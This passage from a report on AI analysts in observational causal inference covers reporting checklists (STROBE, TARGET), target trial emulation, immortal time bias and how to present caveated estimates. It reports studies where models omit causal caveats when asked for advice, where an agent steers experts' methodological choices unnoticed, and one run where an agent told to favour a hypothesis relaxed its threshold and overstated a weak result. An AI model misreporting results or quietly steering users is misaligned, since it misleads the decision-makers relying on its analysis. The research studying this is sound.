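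The dispute matters much less when the distribution comes from data. Clinicians could assess frailty from the full medical notes of 200 randomly chosen patients in each group. If they judged 50% of the untreated and 40% of the treated to be frail, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 20. This estimate is imprecise, but its error is known, and a probabilistic bias analysis can carry that error through to the result. Published studies of similar patients are a weaker source, because doctors elsewhere may prescribe differently.

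A language model can produce a plausible distribution for any hidden cause in seconds, and the output looks the same whether the numbers came from a chart review or from the model's general impression. An AI analyst should therefore state the source of each distribution next to the result and show how the result changes under a more pessimistic distribution. If it has only an impression, it is safer to report the table of limits, which does not attach a probability such as 94% to a guess.

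## What epidemiology's reporting standards require

Developers can adapt existing rules for what an AI analyst should disclose about its assumptions. Since 2007, epidemiologists have published checklists for papers that use observational data, and some journals require authors to complete one. The earliest checklist barely covers identification assumptions, while the newest requires authors to describe them for every effect they estimate.

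### STROBE and its version for genetic instruments

*The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) lists 22 items that a report on an observational study should cover. Authors have to describe their efforts to address bias (item 9) and any sensitivity analyses (item 12), and explain why they adjusted for the confounders they chose (item 16). Item 19 is the most useful for an AI analyst because it covers both the direction and the size of any potential bias, so a bare warning about unmeasured confounding does not meet it.

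An author can still satisfy STROBE without stating an identification assumption. None of its 22 items requires authors to state the estimand or the conditions under which an association equals an effect, partly because many of the studies STROBE covers do not estimate effects. A compliant paper on the blood-pressure drug could report that data on frailty were missing and that this probably exaggerated the benefit by two or three points, yet leave readers unsure whether the estimate of −5 refers to all patients or only to those who took the drug.

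*Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)* (Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) is a more demanding list of 20 items for Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. Authors must explicitly state the assumptions of relevance, independence and the exclusion restriction (item 5) and describe the tests or prior knowledge that support them (item 7). They must then report what those checks found (item 12) and how robust the estimate is to violations of the assumptions (item 13).

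The same four steps would suit any instrument, including clinics' prescribing habits. But item 5 omits monotonicity, which the clinic estimate also requires, so an AI analyst that only copied the item would not state that assumption.

### Writing out the target trial

A target trial is the hypothetical randomised trial that an observational study tries to imitate. In 2016 Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed that researchers write out its protocol and then describe how the records represent each part. For the blood-pressure drug, the result might look like this:

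| Part of the protocol | Target trial | What the records offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure who have never taken the drug | Diagnoses and past prescriptions |
| Strategies | Start the drug within three months of diagnosis, or do not start it that year | Dates on which patients collected the drug |
| Assignment | By chance, at diagnosis | Nothing about what the doctor planned at diagnosis |
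| Start of follow-up | Diagnosis | Date of diagnosis |
| Outcome | Death within a year | A death register |
| Contrast | Difference in risk if everyone followed one strategy or the other | The same difference, after adjustment for confounders |

The assignment row reveals a problem, because the example has not yet defined when a patient counts as having taken the drug. An analyst might follow everyone from diagnosis and count anyone who collected the drug within a year as treated. Patients in the treated group must then have survived until they collected it. Epidemiologists call this waiting period *immortal time*, because nobody in the treated group can die during it. Patients who die while waiting are counted as untreated.

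Suppose the drug does nothing and frailty does not affect who gets it. Doctors plan to give it to 1,234 patients after about 80 days of diet and exercise, and 34 of those patients die before they start.

| Patients grouped by | Deaths in the drug group | Deaths in the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor's plan at diagnosis | 154 of 1,234 (12.5%) | 146 of 1,166 (12.5%) |
| Whether they ever collected the drug | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 180 of 1,200 (15%) |

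The second row contains the death rates used throughout this example. Moving 34 deaths from one group to the other is enough to create the entire apparent 5-point benefit. The E-value is still 2.37, which would suggest that only a fairly strong hidden cause could explain the result, but there is none. Adjusting for frailty would not help. An AI analyst that goes straight from the estimate to a sensitivity analysis for confounding would therefore investigate the wrong problem.

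Because the records do not show the doctor's plan, the analyst cannot sort patients by it. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called *clone-censor-weight*. The analyst copies each patient into both strategies at diagnosis and stops following a copy once the patient departs from its strategy. Someone who dies on day 40 without the drug has so far complied with both strategies, so the death counts under both. The analyst then gives more weight to the remaining copies that resemble those no longer followed. In this example, both strategies would show a death rate of about 12.5%. The weighting requires the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to start the drug and survival.

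The error can be just as large in real data. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of a chemotherapy treatment for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that treated patients died at about half the rate of the others. When the researchers imitated the design of an existing trial, the ratio was 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

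The eligibility row guards against a different error, *prevalent user bias*. If the study includes people who have taken the drug for years, it leaves out those who died or stopped early because of side effects. An observational study of hormone therapy compared current users with non-users and suggested the therapy protected women from heart disease. A randomised trial later found a higher risk. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the observational data, comparing women just starting the therapy with women who were not, and found a similarly increased risk.

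Design errors of this kind are common. Yaacoub and colleagues examined 200 observational studies of drugs, and later summaries give different figures for the share with at least one such bias, 70% and more than 75%.

A sound design does not remove confounding, so emulations can still get the wrong answer. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs where the emulation matched the trial closely, for example by using the same comparison drug and an outcome that the records captured well. Some of the disagreement therefore probably arose because the emulation and the trial addressed slightly different questions.

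### What TARGET makes authors state

The checklist for such studies is the TARGET statement, which appeared in September 2025. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, began with a review of published emulations that produced 44 candidate items. Eighteen experts from six countries rated them in two rounds of an online survey, and an 18-member panel drafted the checklist at a three-day meeting in June 2024. After 108 people had tried out the draft, the final version had 21 items. Those that concern assumptions are these:

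| Items | What authors report | Possible entry for the blood-pressure drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1c | Key assumptions, in the abstract | The estimate assumes no unmeasured confounding, but frailty is missing |
| 6a–6f | The estimand, part by part | The target trial column of the protocol above |
| 6g | Assumptions that even the randomised trial would need | Patients who drop out are at the same risk as similar patients who stay |
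| 7a–7f | How the records represent each part | "Started the drug" means collecting a first prescription |
| 7g | Assumptions behind each estimand without randomisation, and the reasons for choosing the covariates | Given age and initial blood pressure, doctors' choices were unrelated to patients' risk |
| 7h, 14 | All sensitivity analyses and their results | The E-value, and cancer deaths as a negative control |
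| 15, 16 | What the result means under the assumptions, and how plausible they are | Doctors probably did consider frailty, so the true benefit is probably smaller |

Separating item 6g from item 7g helps readers see which assumptions come from the lack of randomisation. It also helps them see that a trial would not always settle the question, because a trial with many dropouts needs assumptions too.

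TARGET has gaps that matter for an AI analyst. The notes on item 7g explain unconfoundedness but do not mention positivity, so a report could follow them and still fail to mention the patients whom no doctor would treat. Cashin and colleagues also did not design the checklist for studies that use instruments, so the clinic study would need STROBE-MR's items on assumptions, plus one on monotonicity.

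### Stating an assumption and judging it

A completed checklist shows that a report contains the necessary information, but not that its result is right. Von Elm and colleagues took some of their examples of good reporting from studies whose results later research did not confirm. Cashin and colleagues likewise warn against using TARGET to rate a study's quality.

For that purpose, reviewers have ROBINS-I, a tool from 2016 for assessing the risk of bias in non-randomised studies. Reviewers rate seven sources of bias:

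- confounding
- selection of participants
- classification of treatments
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

A study's worst rating largely determines its overall rating. When Wang and colleagues applied the tool, one "serious" rating was enough to make a study's overall risk at least serious.

A paper on the blood-pressure drug could state that doctors considered frailty and that the records omit it. That would be good reporting under items 7g and 16, but a ROBINS-I reviewer would probably still rate the risk of bias from confounding as serious. A reviewer would rate the analysis with immortal time poorly on the classification of treatments if the paper described how patients were grouped, but otherwise might never find the error. An AI analyst should therefore complete the checklist, and someone else should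 rate the risk of bias.

### How often human authors comply

Papers by human researchers set a low baseline for judging AI analysts. *Transparent and complete reporting of confounding in observational research* (Larsson, 2022) describes a review by Munkholm and colleagues of 120 papers from five psychiatry journals. Only 55% used the term "confounding" in the abstract or discussion. About 20% mentioned that some confounding might remain after adjustment, and very few included any caution about it in their conclusions.

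We might expect researchers who explicitly emulate a target trial to do better. In *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, Hansford, Cashin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 studies that took this approach.

| What the paper reported | Share of 200 studies |
| --- | --- |
| Variables it adjusted for | 94% |
| Unconfoundedness | 79% |
| Any sensitivity analysis for its assumptions | 66% |
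| How the authors chose the variables | 39% |
| Possible unmeasured confounders | 37% |
| Positivity | 14% |
| Consistency | 7% |
| No assumption at all | 18% |

Most of these authors knew that they had to assume unconfoundedness, but few said what might make it false. Sensitivity analyses appeared in 131 studies (66%), but in 42 of them the analysis that the reviewers recorded was a different way of adjusting for confounders, such as weighting instead of regression. Both methods assume that the same measured covariates are sufficient, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold if there were an unmeasured confounder. Only 23 studies used a negative control, and only 15 used an E-value.

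Ren, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, found similar problems in 237 emulations from 2017 to 2023, most of them from highly ranked journals. In 43.5%, at least one of the seven core parts of the protocol was missing. Although 78.1% included some sensitivity analysis, only 30.8% used a statistical method to assess unmeasured confounding. In 15.2%, eligibility depended on information from after the start of follow-up, one of the errors the protocol should prevent. Many also specified a target trial that measured the effect of being assigned a treatment, but then estimated the effect of sticking to it.

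These percentages are hard to compare with the results for AI analysts, because the human authors were writing full papers about causal effects for peer review, while the models in Zhang and Coston's tests were answering short requests for predictive code. In those tests, the newer models named at least one assumption in 21% of correct responses when the prompt dictated the method, whereas 82% of the human emulations stated at least one. A fair comparison would apply the same questions to both kinds of report. *Evaluation of confounding in epidemiologic studies assessing alcohol consumption* has six suitable questions, including whether the authors name specific confounders that they did not adjust for, whether they judge residual confounding likely to have affected the findings, and whether the conclusions mention it.

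An AI analyst should do better than the average human analyst, who leaves positivity out of most reports. When it cannot think of a confounder the analysis left out, it can follow a suggestion by VanderWeele and Mathur and state that the analysis controlled for every known confounder. A specialist can then dispute that claim. Other fields are further behind. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers on the inner workings of neural networks disclose the identification assumptions for their causal claims, after an audit of 30 papers found none with a section on them.

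### Whether checklists have helped

On the simplest evidence, STROBE appears to have improved reporting. Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting*, scored 456 papers from four dermatology journals. The median paper met 48% of the applicable items in 2004–05 and 58% in 2008–10, after STROBE appeared.

But the median had already reached 58% in 2006–07. Average scores had been rising by about 1.2 percentage points every six months before STROBE was published, and that rate did not detectably change afterwards. The estimated change was −0.4 points per six months, with an interval from −2.2 to +1.4, so a modest benefit remains possible. The before-and-after comparison was misleading because it relied on the assumption that reporting would have stayed the same without STROBE. Across the whole period, only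 27% of papers adequately described their efforts to address bias, and 46% adequately discussed their limitations. The scoring was lenient, since a paper could pass a multi-part item by meeting half its parts.

Later studies are not much more encouraging. *Quality of observational studies in prestigious journals of occupational medicine and health* found that, 11 years after STROBE's release, papers reported about 63% of its items. *Quality of Reporting and Study Design of CKD Cohort Studies*, a review of kidney disease research, concluded that STROBE may have improved some aspects of reporting but found no evidence of better methods. In the 2023 review of emulations, papers that cited a guideline described the emulation no better than papers that cited none. Most of them cited STROBE, which has no items on the target trial, so this result is little evidence about whether a more specific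 checklist would help.

TARGET is too recent to be judged in the same way. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that *PLOS Medicine* would ask that new emulations follow it. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, expect the usual obstacles, such as lack of awareness and extra work for researchers.

An AI analyst removes most of the extra work, but it can fill in a form without understanding it, as people sometimes do. *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* is an observational study of an inherited disease that cites TARGET and includes a protocol table. The table gives the assignment procedure as "Randomized" for both the target trial and the observational data. It gives the treatment strategy as changing a patient's mutation, which no doctor could do. Under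 consistency and no interference, the authors list the covariates they adjusted for, which belong under unconfoundedness. All of these cells are filled in, so software that checked only for blanks would pass them.

### Regulators' guidance

NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to use, emphasises the target trial in its 2022 framework for evidence from routine records. The European Medicines Agency issued a reflection paper in 2025 on using such records in regulatory decisions. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin report that both bodies endorse the target trial approach. A company that submits an AI-written analysis to them should therefore expect the same questions about eligibility, the start of follow-up and confounding as it would for a human-written one.

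In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company would define the question that the model helps to answer and the model's exact role, assess the risk of a wrong output, and document evidence that the model is credible in that role. Such evidence could show that an AI analyst reliably builds the right patient groups and runs the right regression, but not that doctors ignored frailty when they prescribed the drug. A submission would therefore need an argument about confounding as well as evidence that the model is credible.

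### Systems that automate target trial emulation

Developers have mostly automated the part of an emulation that turns a protocol into patient groups, which corresponds to TARGET's items on mapping. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in which a language-model agent carries out a protocol that researchers supply. Mapping is difficult because a hospital database may hold one date for ordering a drug and another for giving it, and a program that uses the wrong date will still run.

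Li and colleagues tested the system on four synthetic databases. In the three complex ones, after receiving a clarification of one study requirement, it produced all five required outputs correctly in 137 of 144 runs (95.1%). When the agent had to search the same library of local procedures, instead of receiving the relevant ones at each step, it succeeded in 87 runs (60.4%). Across all four databases, revising the work after a clarification fixed 19 runs of the full system but broke 11 that had been correct.

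Li and colleagues also tested two other systems, which they had adapted to the task. On the largest database, one ran successfully in 41 of 48 attempts but got everything right only once. The other ran in 23 and never got everything right. Many of the programs that ran returned no patients, although eligible patients existed.

The test measures whether the patient groups match the protocol, so a system could get a perfect score without stating any assumptions. Li and colleagues cite the need to report how the records represent the protocol. Investigators at the Mayo Clinic review the groups before the analysis proceeds. That review could catch the immortal time in the blood-pressure study, but only someone who asks how doctors chose patients would find out about frailty.

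*TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system but reports no test results. The system's agents would first emulate a completed trial and measure the difference between the emulation's result and the trial's. They would then use that difference to correct an emulation of a trial nobody has run, such as one testing the same drug for another disease. If the first emulation gave −5 points and the real trial −2, the system could allow for a similar 3-point bias in the second emulation.

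This replaces the assumption of no bias with the assumption that the bias carries over, which the new records cannot confirm either. For example, doctors might consider frailty when treating one disease but not the other. Habibdoust and Song recognise this and have one agent judge whether the gap is transferable, with the option to stop or flag the result. They also want the system to log every agent's actions and document each departure from the original trial's protocol. The log would help with TARGET's items on mapping, but the transferability judgment would still need a justification that a clinician could check.

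### What the checklists leave out for AI-written work

The standards are written for human authors, so they omit facts that matter when an AI does the analysis. TARGET's notes recommend naming the statistical software and its version. For an AI analyst, the equivalent is naming the exact model, the tools it could use and the full prompts.

The number of analyses also needs its own entry. STROBE mentions multiple analyses as a reason for caution, and TARGET covers all sensitivity analyses. Neither requires authors to say how many analyses they tried and dropped, or whether they chose the main one before seeing results. A human team might not remember how many it dropped, but an agent's software can record the number automatically.

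The checklists also have no place to record who stands behind each assumption. In a human paper, the named authors take responsibility for all of them. When an AI analyst writes that doctors did not consider frailty, readers cannot tell whether any clinician has said so. For the blood-pressure study, a supplement to the TARGET checklist could read:

> "A language model chose the covariates and wrote the code and the report. The appendix gives the model's version and all prompts. The model ran 14 analyses, having chosen the main one before seeing any results. A doctor from one of the clinics confirmed that follow-up starts at the right visit and that doctors judged frailty by eye. The model proposed the assumption that treated and untreated patients of the same age and initial blood pressure were at equal risk. No clinician has endorsed this assumption, and the doctor's account of how colleagues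 judged frailty is a reason to doubt it."

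## Telling a decision-maker how far to trust the estimate

A completed checklist is useful to a reviewer who has time to read the appendix, but a hospital manager deciding whether to recommend the blood-pressure drug may read only a summary or a slide based on it. An AI analyst may write that slide too, and models seem especially likely to leave out their doubts when asked for advice.

### Caution that disappears when someone asks for advice

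*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four models six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that had an obvious rival explanation. In one, report-writing time fell by 40% after a company adopted AI, but the company had also improved its workflow. In another, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because the firms that bought agents already wanted fewer meetings.

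In the academic version of each prompt, Okumura asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical version, the question was what management should do, with the answer in a form suitable for a management meeting. Okumura ran each version ten times per model, for 480 replies in all.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored every reply on a scale from 0 to 3. A reply got 1 for a vague reservation such as "please consider carefully", 2 for a specific rival explanation such as a confounder or reverse causation, and 3 for calling for a control group or something similar. The table shows how many of 60 replies scored at least 2. The last column comes from a separate run, in which Okumura followed each piece of advice with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

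| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice, then asked to reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 10 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 11 | 59 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 4 | 44 |

The wording of the request for advice mattered a great deal. In five scenarios, the user took some action for granted, for example by asking how to explain the change effectively to management, and only 1 of 200 replies scored 2 or more. In the sixth, the user asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI, and 34 of 40 replies scored 2 or more.

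The experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for advice, because the academic prompt and the follow-up sentence both mention causal relationships. The models may have discussed causation only because the prompt brought it up. A cleaner test would add a request for advice that mentions causation and an academic request that does not. The sixth scenario suggests that models can raise the issue without a cue, but it is only one scenario, and Okumura separated it from the others only after seeing the results. The follow-up also came in the same conversation, where any request to reconsider is a hint that something is wrong.

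Okumura also limited replies to about 1,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A reply that began with an action plan could have reached the limit before its caveats, whereas a reply about causation would start with them. A smaller worry is that one of the tested models was also the judge. Okumura scored 50 of Opus 4.7's replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 90% of them, and judging errors are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 80 percentage points. All the prompts were in Japanese, and newer models have replaced all four that were tested. In Zhang and Coston's tests, newer models were much better at naming assumptions, so the current rates may be higher.

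Even the high scores are weak evidence of useful caution, because "there may be confounders" was enough to earn a 2. The follow-up sentence takes little effort and is worth using, but a manager will send it only after suspecting a problem. Okumura's scale also measures only whether a reply contains a reservation, and a model could add one without changing its recommendation.

### Readers who do not object

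A caveat such as "readers should judge whether doctors took frailty into account" works only if readers do so. The Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), suggests that even experts often don't. In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

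Each participant worked with Claude Code. On four design choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- adjust for differences in levels between farms, or use difference-in-differences
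- assess the whole membership, or only the farms that enrolled
- weight farms equally, or by how much they produce

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Adjusting for levels requires unconfoundedness, while difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, so for many participants a coin flip determined which unverifiable assumption their conclusion depended on. The choice of farms also changes the estimand.

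The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but the direct effect of that preference on the recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. The four earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

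When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who asks "did you check this yourself?" could therefore get a sincere yes that is weak evidence of an independent check.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that in 39% of the decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The agent was following instructions to argue for one side, the task used synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. But agents favor some options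 even without such instructions. Without them, the agent in this study chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The participants would not necessarily have done better alone. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese account, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Expertise may help people detect errors more than it helps them choose between defensible options. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work.

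An AI analyst should therefore make the objection itself and state its consequence. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. If the AI analyst asks a doctor how patients were chosen for the blood-pressure drug before showing any estimate, the doctor's answer also adds evidence that the records lack, and the estimate cannot have influenced that answer.

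### Causal words, associational words

Researchers disagree about whether to call −5 percentage points an "effect" of the drug. Miguel Hernán argued in *The C-Word* (2018) that researchers with a causal goal should say so. Adjusting for frailty makes sense only if the goal is to learn what the drug does, because the raw death rates, 10% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients, already describe the association.

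*Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024) describes how medical journals could put a similar view into practice. Dahabreh, a statistical editor of *JAMA*, and Bibbins-Domingo, its editor in chief, want authors to state the causal question, the estimand, the study design and the assumptions, explain how the data can answer the question, and then judge whether a causal interpretation is tenable. The result takes an "if-then" form, such as "if treated and untreated patients were otherwise at equal risk, the drug prevents five deaths per hundred." Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo do not expect most observational studies to pass the last step, judging tenability, which requires people who know the setting.

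*JAMA*'s instructions to authors have reserved words such as "effect" for randomised trials and required "association" for everything else. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* also rules out causal language for observational studies. There is a good case for such rules, because an editor can apply them without deciding whether an assumption is plausible, and authors cannot argue their way around them. Readers may also remember "prevents five deaths" and forget the assumption behind it. The case is stronger for AI analysts, because they can write a persuasive defence of any assumption.

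An association alone does not justify a manager's decision to recommend the drug, which makes sense only if the drug itself lowers the risk of death. A report that avoids the word "effect" but recommends wider use therefore makes a causal claim without defending it. Of the 66 articles reviewed in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, 59 used the term "risk factor", and some of those discussed risk factors as targets for intervention. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo add that associational wording makes such claims harder to criticise. If a paper claims only an association, its authors can dismiss an objection about confounding as irrelevant.

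*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) tested whether associational wording makes readers more careful. Its 142 participants, mostly academic psychologists and doctoral students, read two abstracts of hypothetical studies, one in causal language and one in associational. They rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the wording was associational. They also considered the policy recommendations at least as well supported with that wording, although the recommendations made sense only if the relationship was causal.

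The evidence is limited because only 55 of the 142 participants met the criteria that the researchers had registered in advance. Most of the others failed a question about how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language. The correct answer was one, but 53 people said both. Some may have read carelessly, but people who read "predicts" as "causes" would also make this mistake. In *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines* (2017), Adams and colleagues similarly found that participants did not consistently distinguish "associated with" from "might cause".

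These experiments are evidence against relying on associational wording as protection, but they did not test the conditional form that Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo recommend. Research on other kinds of caveats is mildly encouraging. Bott and colleagues (2019) state their finding in their title, *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest*. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) found that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a purely verbal statement of uncertainty tended to lower it more. Its examples included unemployment figures rather than causal effects. Still, an AI analyst has little reason to fear that a specific, numerical caveat will make readers dismiss the whole report.

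On balance, the conditional causal statement is the best default for a decision-maker. The condition should be in the same sentence as the number, so that people are less likely to quote the number without it.

### When to give a range, or no estimate

When the assumption behind the single number is not credible, Manski's alternative is to report only the range that credible assumptions support. The report then leaves out −5, so nobody can quote it without its condition.

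Such ranges are often wide, but even one that includes no effect can support a decision. Suppose the hospital's doctors agree that the untreated patients were frailer, and that with the same treatment they would have died at up to 1.5 times the rate of the treated patients. Ignoring sampling error, the drug then prevents between zero and five deaths per hundred. As before, its side effects are as bad as one death per hundred.

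| Deaths the drug prevents per hundred | Loss from recommending it | Loss from not recommending it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Recommending the drug risks a loss of at most one, while not recommending it risks a loss of up to four. The *minimax-regret* rule, which Manski has recommended for decisions of this kind, chooses the option with the smaller worst loss, so here it favours recommending the drug. That choice depends on whose losses count. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* notes that clinical trials emphasise avoiding false positives because introducing an unhelpful drug can be costly. If a regulator considers an unhelpful drug five times as bad as the side effects alone, the worst loss from approval rises to five, and the rule favours rejecting the drug. An AI analyst can present the range and the table, but it should ask the decision-maker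 how to weigh the losses.

An AI analyst should give a range when an assumption is doubtful, but decline to give an estimate that relies on an assumption if there is good evidence that the assumption is false. In the immortal-time example, misgrouped deaths created the whole benefit. Reporting −5 with a warning would be wrong there, because the analyst knows how the error arose and can say which dates or which redesign would fix it. Similarly, it should not estimate the drug's effect on patients with severe kidney disease if no doctor gives them the drug.

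AI agents may not withhold an unreliable estimate on their own. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had an AI agent repeat a difference-in-differences analysis. Modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the method, but the agent did not reach that conclusion in any run. The critic in the Netflix workflow by Chou and colleagues usually withheld approval when overlap was poor, perhaps because that workflow required a check and gave a separate role the power to refuse.

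### A worked report

Suppose the manager asks whether to recommend the drug to all newly diagnosed adults. In this version of the study, the records also include age, initial blood pressure, dates and doses, and adjusting for age and blood pressure leaves the estimate at −5 points. A doctor from one of the clinics has answered questions about prescribing. A boilerplate summary might read:

> "After adjustment for relevant covariates, treatment was associated with significantly lower one-year mortality (risk difference −5.0 percentage points, 95% CI −7.6 to −2.4). As in any observational study, residual confounding is possible. The findings call for caution, but they support wider use of the drug."

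The mention of confounding would probably earn a 2 on Okumura's scale, but "with caution" doesn't tell the manager what to do. The final sentence turns the association into advice without justifying that step, and conclusions like this can stop matching the numbers. In one run by Alizadeh and colleagues, an agent told to favour the hypothesis relaxed its own threshold, describing a result with a p-value of 0.10 as "the largest negative point estimate".

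A more useful report would begin:

> "If patients who got this drug and patients who did not were otherwise at equal risk, the drug prevents about five deaths per hundred newly diagnosed adults in the first year (95% interval: 2.4 to 7.6). They probably were not, because doctors tended to withhold the drug from frail patients. If the difference in frailty was large, the drug might prevent only about one death per hundred, the smallest benefit that would justify its side effects."

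The assumptions come next, with the one most likely to change the decision at the top:

| Assumption | Status | Violation that would change the decision | Data that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated and untreated patients of the same age and blood pressure were at equal risk | Unsupported. A doctor reports that frail patients got the drug less often. Cancer, which the drug could not have affected, killed 20 treated and 30 untreated patients. | Two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients were frail, and frailty tripled the risk of death | Frailty ratings from the notes of 200 patients in each group |
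| Follow-up began at the same point for everyone | Checked. All 1,200 treated patients collected the drug on the day of diagnosis. | 34 early deaths counted in the wrong group could create the whole benefit | Already in the records |
| Every kind of patient could receive either option | Checked. Each combination of age group and blood-pressure level has at least 40 patients on each option, and the prescribing guideline excludes none of them. | A large group that doctors never treat | Already in the records and the guideline |
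| "Taking the drug" means much the same thing for everyone | Checked. Of the 1,200, 1,080 took the standard dose, and 10% of them died, the same as on the higher dose. | A benefit only at the higher dose | Already in the records, though only 120 patients took the higher dose |
| One patient's treatment does not affect another's survival | Argued for. High blood pressure is not infectious. | None that seems plausible | None needed |

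The frailty figures in the top row give a hidden ratio of (1 + 2 × ⅔) / (1 + 2 × ⅓) = 1.4, which is enough to cut the benefit to about one death prevented per hundred. A manager can put these figures to a doctor as a question about patients, which is hard to do with an E-value.

The proposed review of notes is large enough to be informative. If the true difference in frailty were 33 percentage points, 200 patients in each group would give a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 43 points, so the review could tell a difference that large from a small one. It could not rule out some other hidden cause, and the report should say so. To avoid arguing for only one side, the report could then add:

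> "The case for recommending the drug now is that only a large difference in frailty would remove most of the benefit, and each month of delay may lead to more deaths. The case for waiting is that nobody has measured frailty, the cancer deaths are some evidence of a difference, and a review of 400 patients' notes could show how large it is."

The first two sentences of the report should give the effect in units that matter to the decision, the people it covers, the condition it depends on, and the doubt most likely to change the decision. E-values, the adjustment method, the software and the assumptions that passed their checks can go on later pages or in an appendix. Any failed check should go near the top, and if the analyst chose the main analysis after seeing the results, that should be disclosed there too.

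If the manager asks for a slide that explains the benefit effectively to the board, the AI analyst can make one, but the slide has to state the condition next to the number: "Five fewer deaths per hundred, if frail patients were as likely as others to get the drug, which doctors say they were not."

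## Checking whether the stated assumptions are complete and supported

The report for the hospital manager lists five assumptions about the blood-pressure drug and gives each a status, such as "checked" or "unsupported". An AI analyst can fill in this list carelessly, so someone should check it before the manager acts on the report. The checker can assess whether the report names every assumption the analysis needs, whether the evidence cited for each assumption is relevant to it, and whether the report describes the analysis the AI actually ran. The checker can't grade the estimate itself, because nobody knows the drug's true effect.

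People can check the stated assumptions by hand, but AI analysts write reports faster than people can read them. Researchers have therefore begun to automate the checking, mostly with other language models, and those checkers need testing too.

### Testing a checker with planted flaws

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that checks difference-in-differences studies. Its rubric has eleven parts. Some are identification assumptions, such as parallel trends and no anticipation (people did not change their behaviour before the policy began). Others cover the comparison group, the standard errors and the measurement of the data. Each part links an assumption to something one should observe if it holds, and then to the evidence a credible paper would report. The first row of this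 table comes from ARGUS, and the other two apply the same format to the blood-pressure study.

| Assumption | What one should then observe | Evidence to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel trends | Similar trends in both groups before the policy | Estimates for the earlier periods, close to zero |
| Equal risk, given age and blood pressure | Similar death rates from causes the drug cannot affect | Cancer deaths in each group, and a doctor's account of prescribing |
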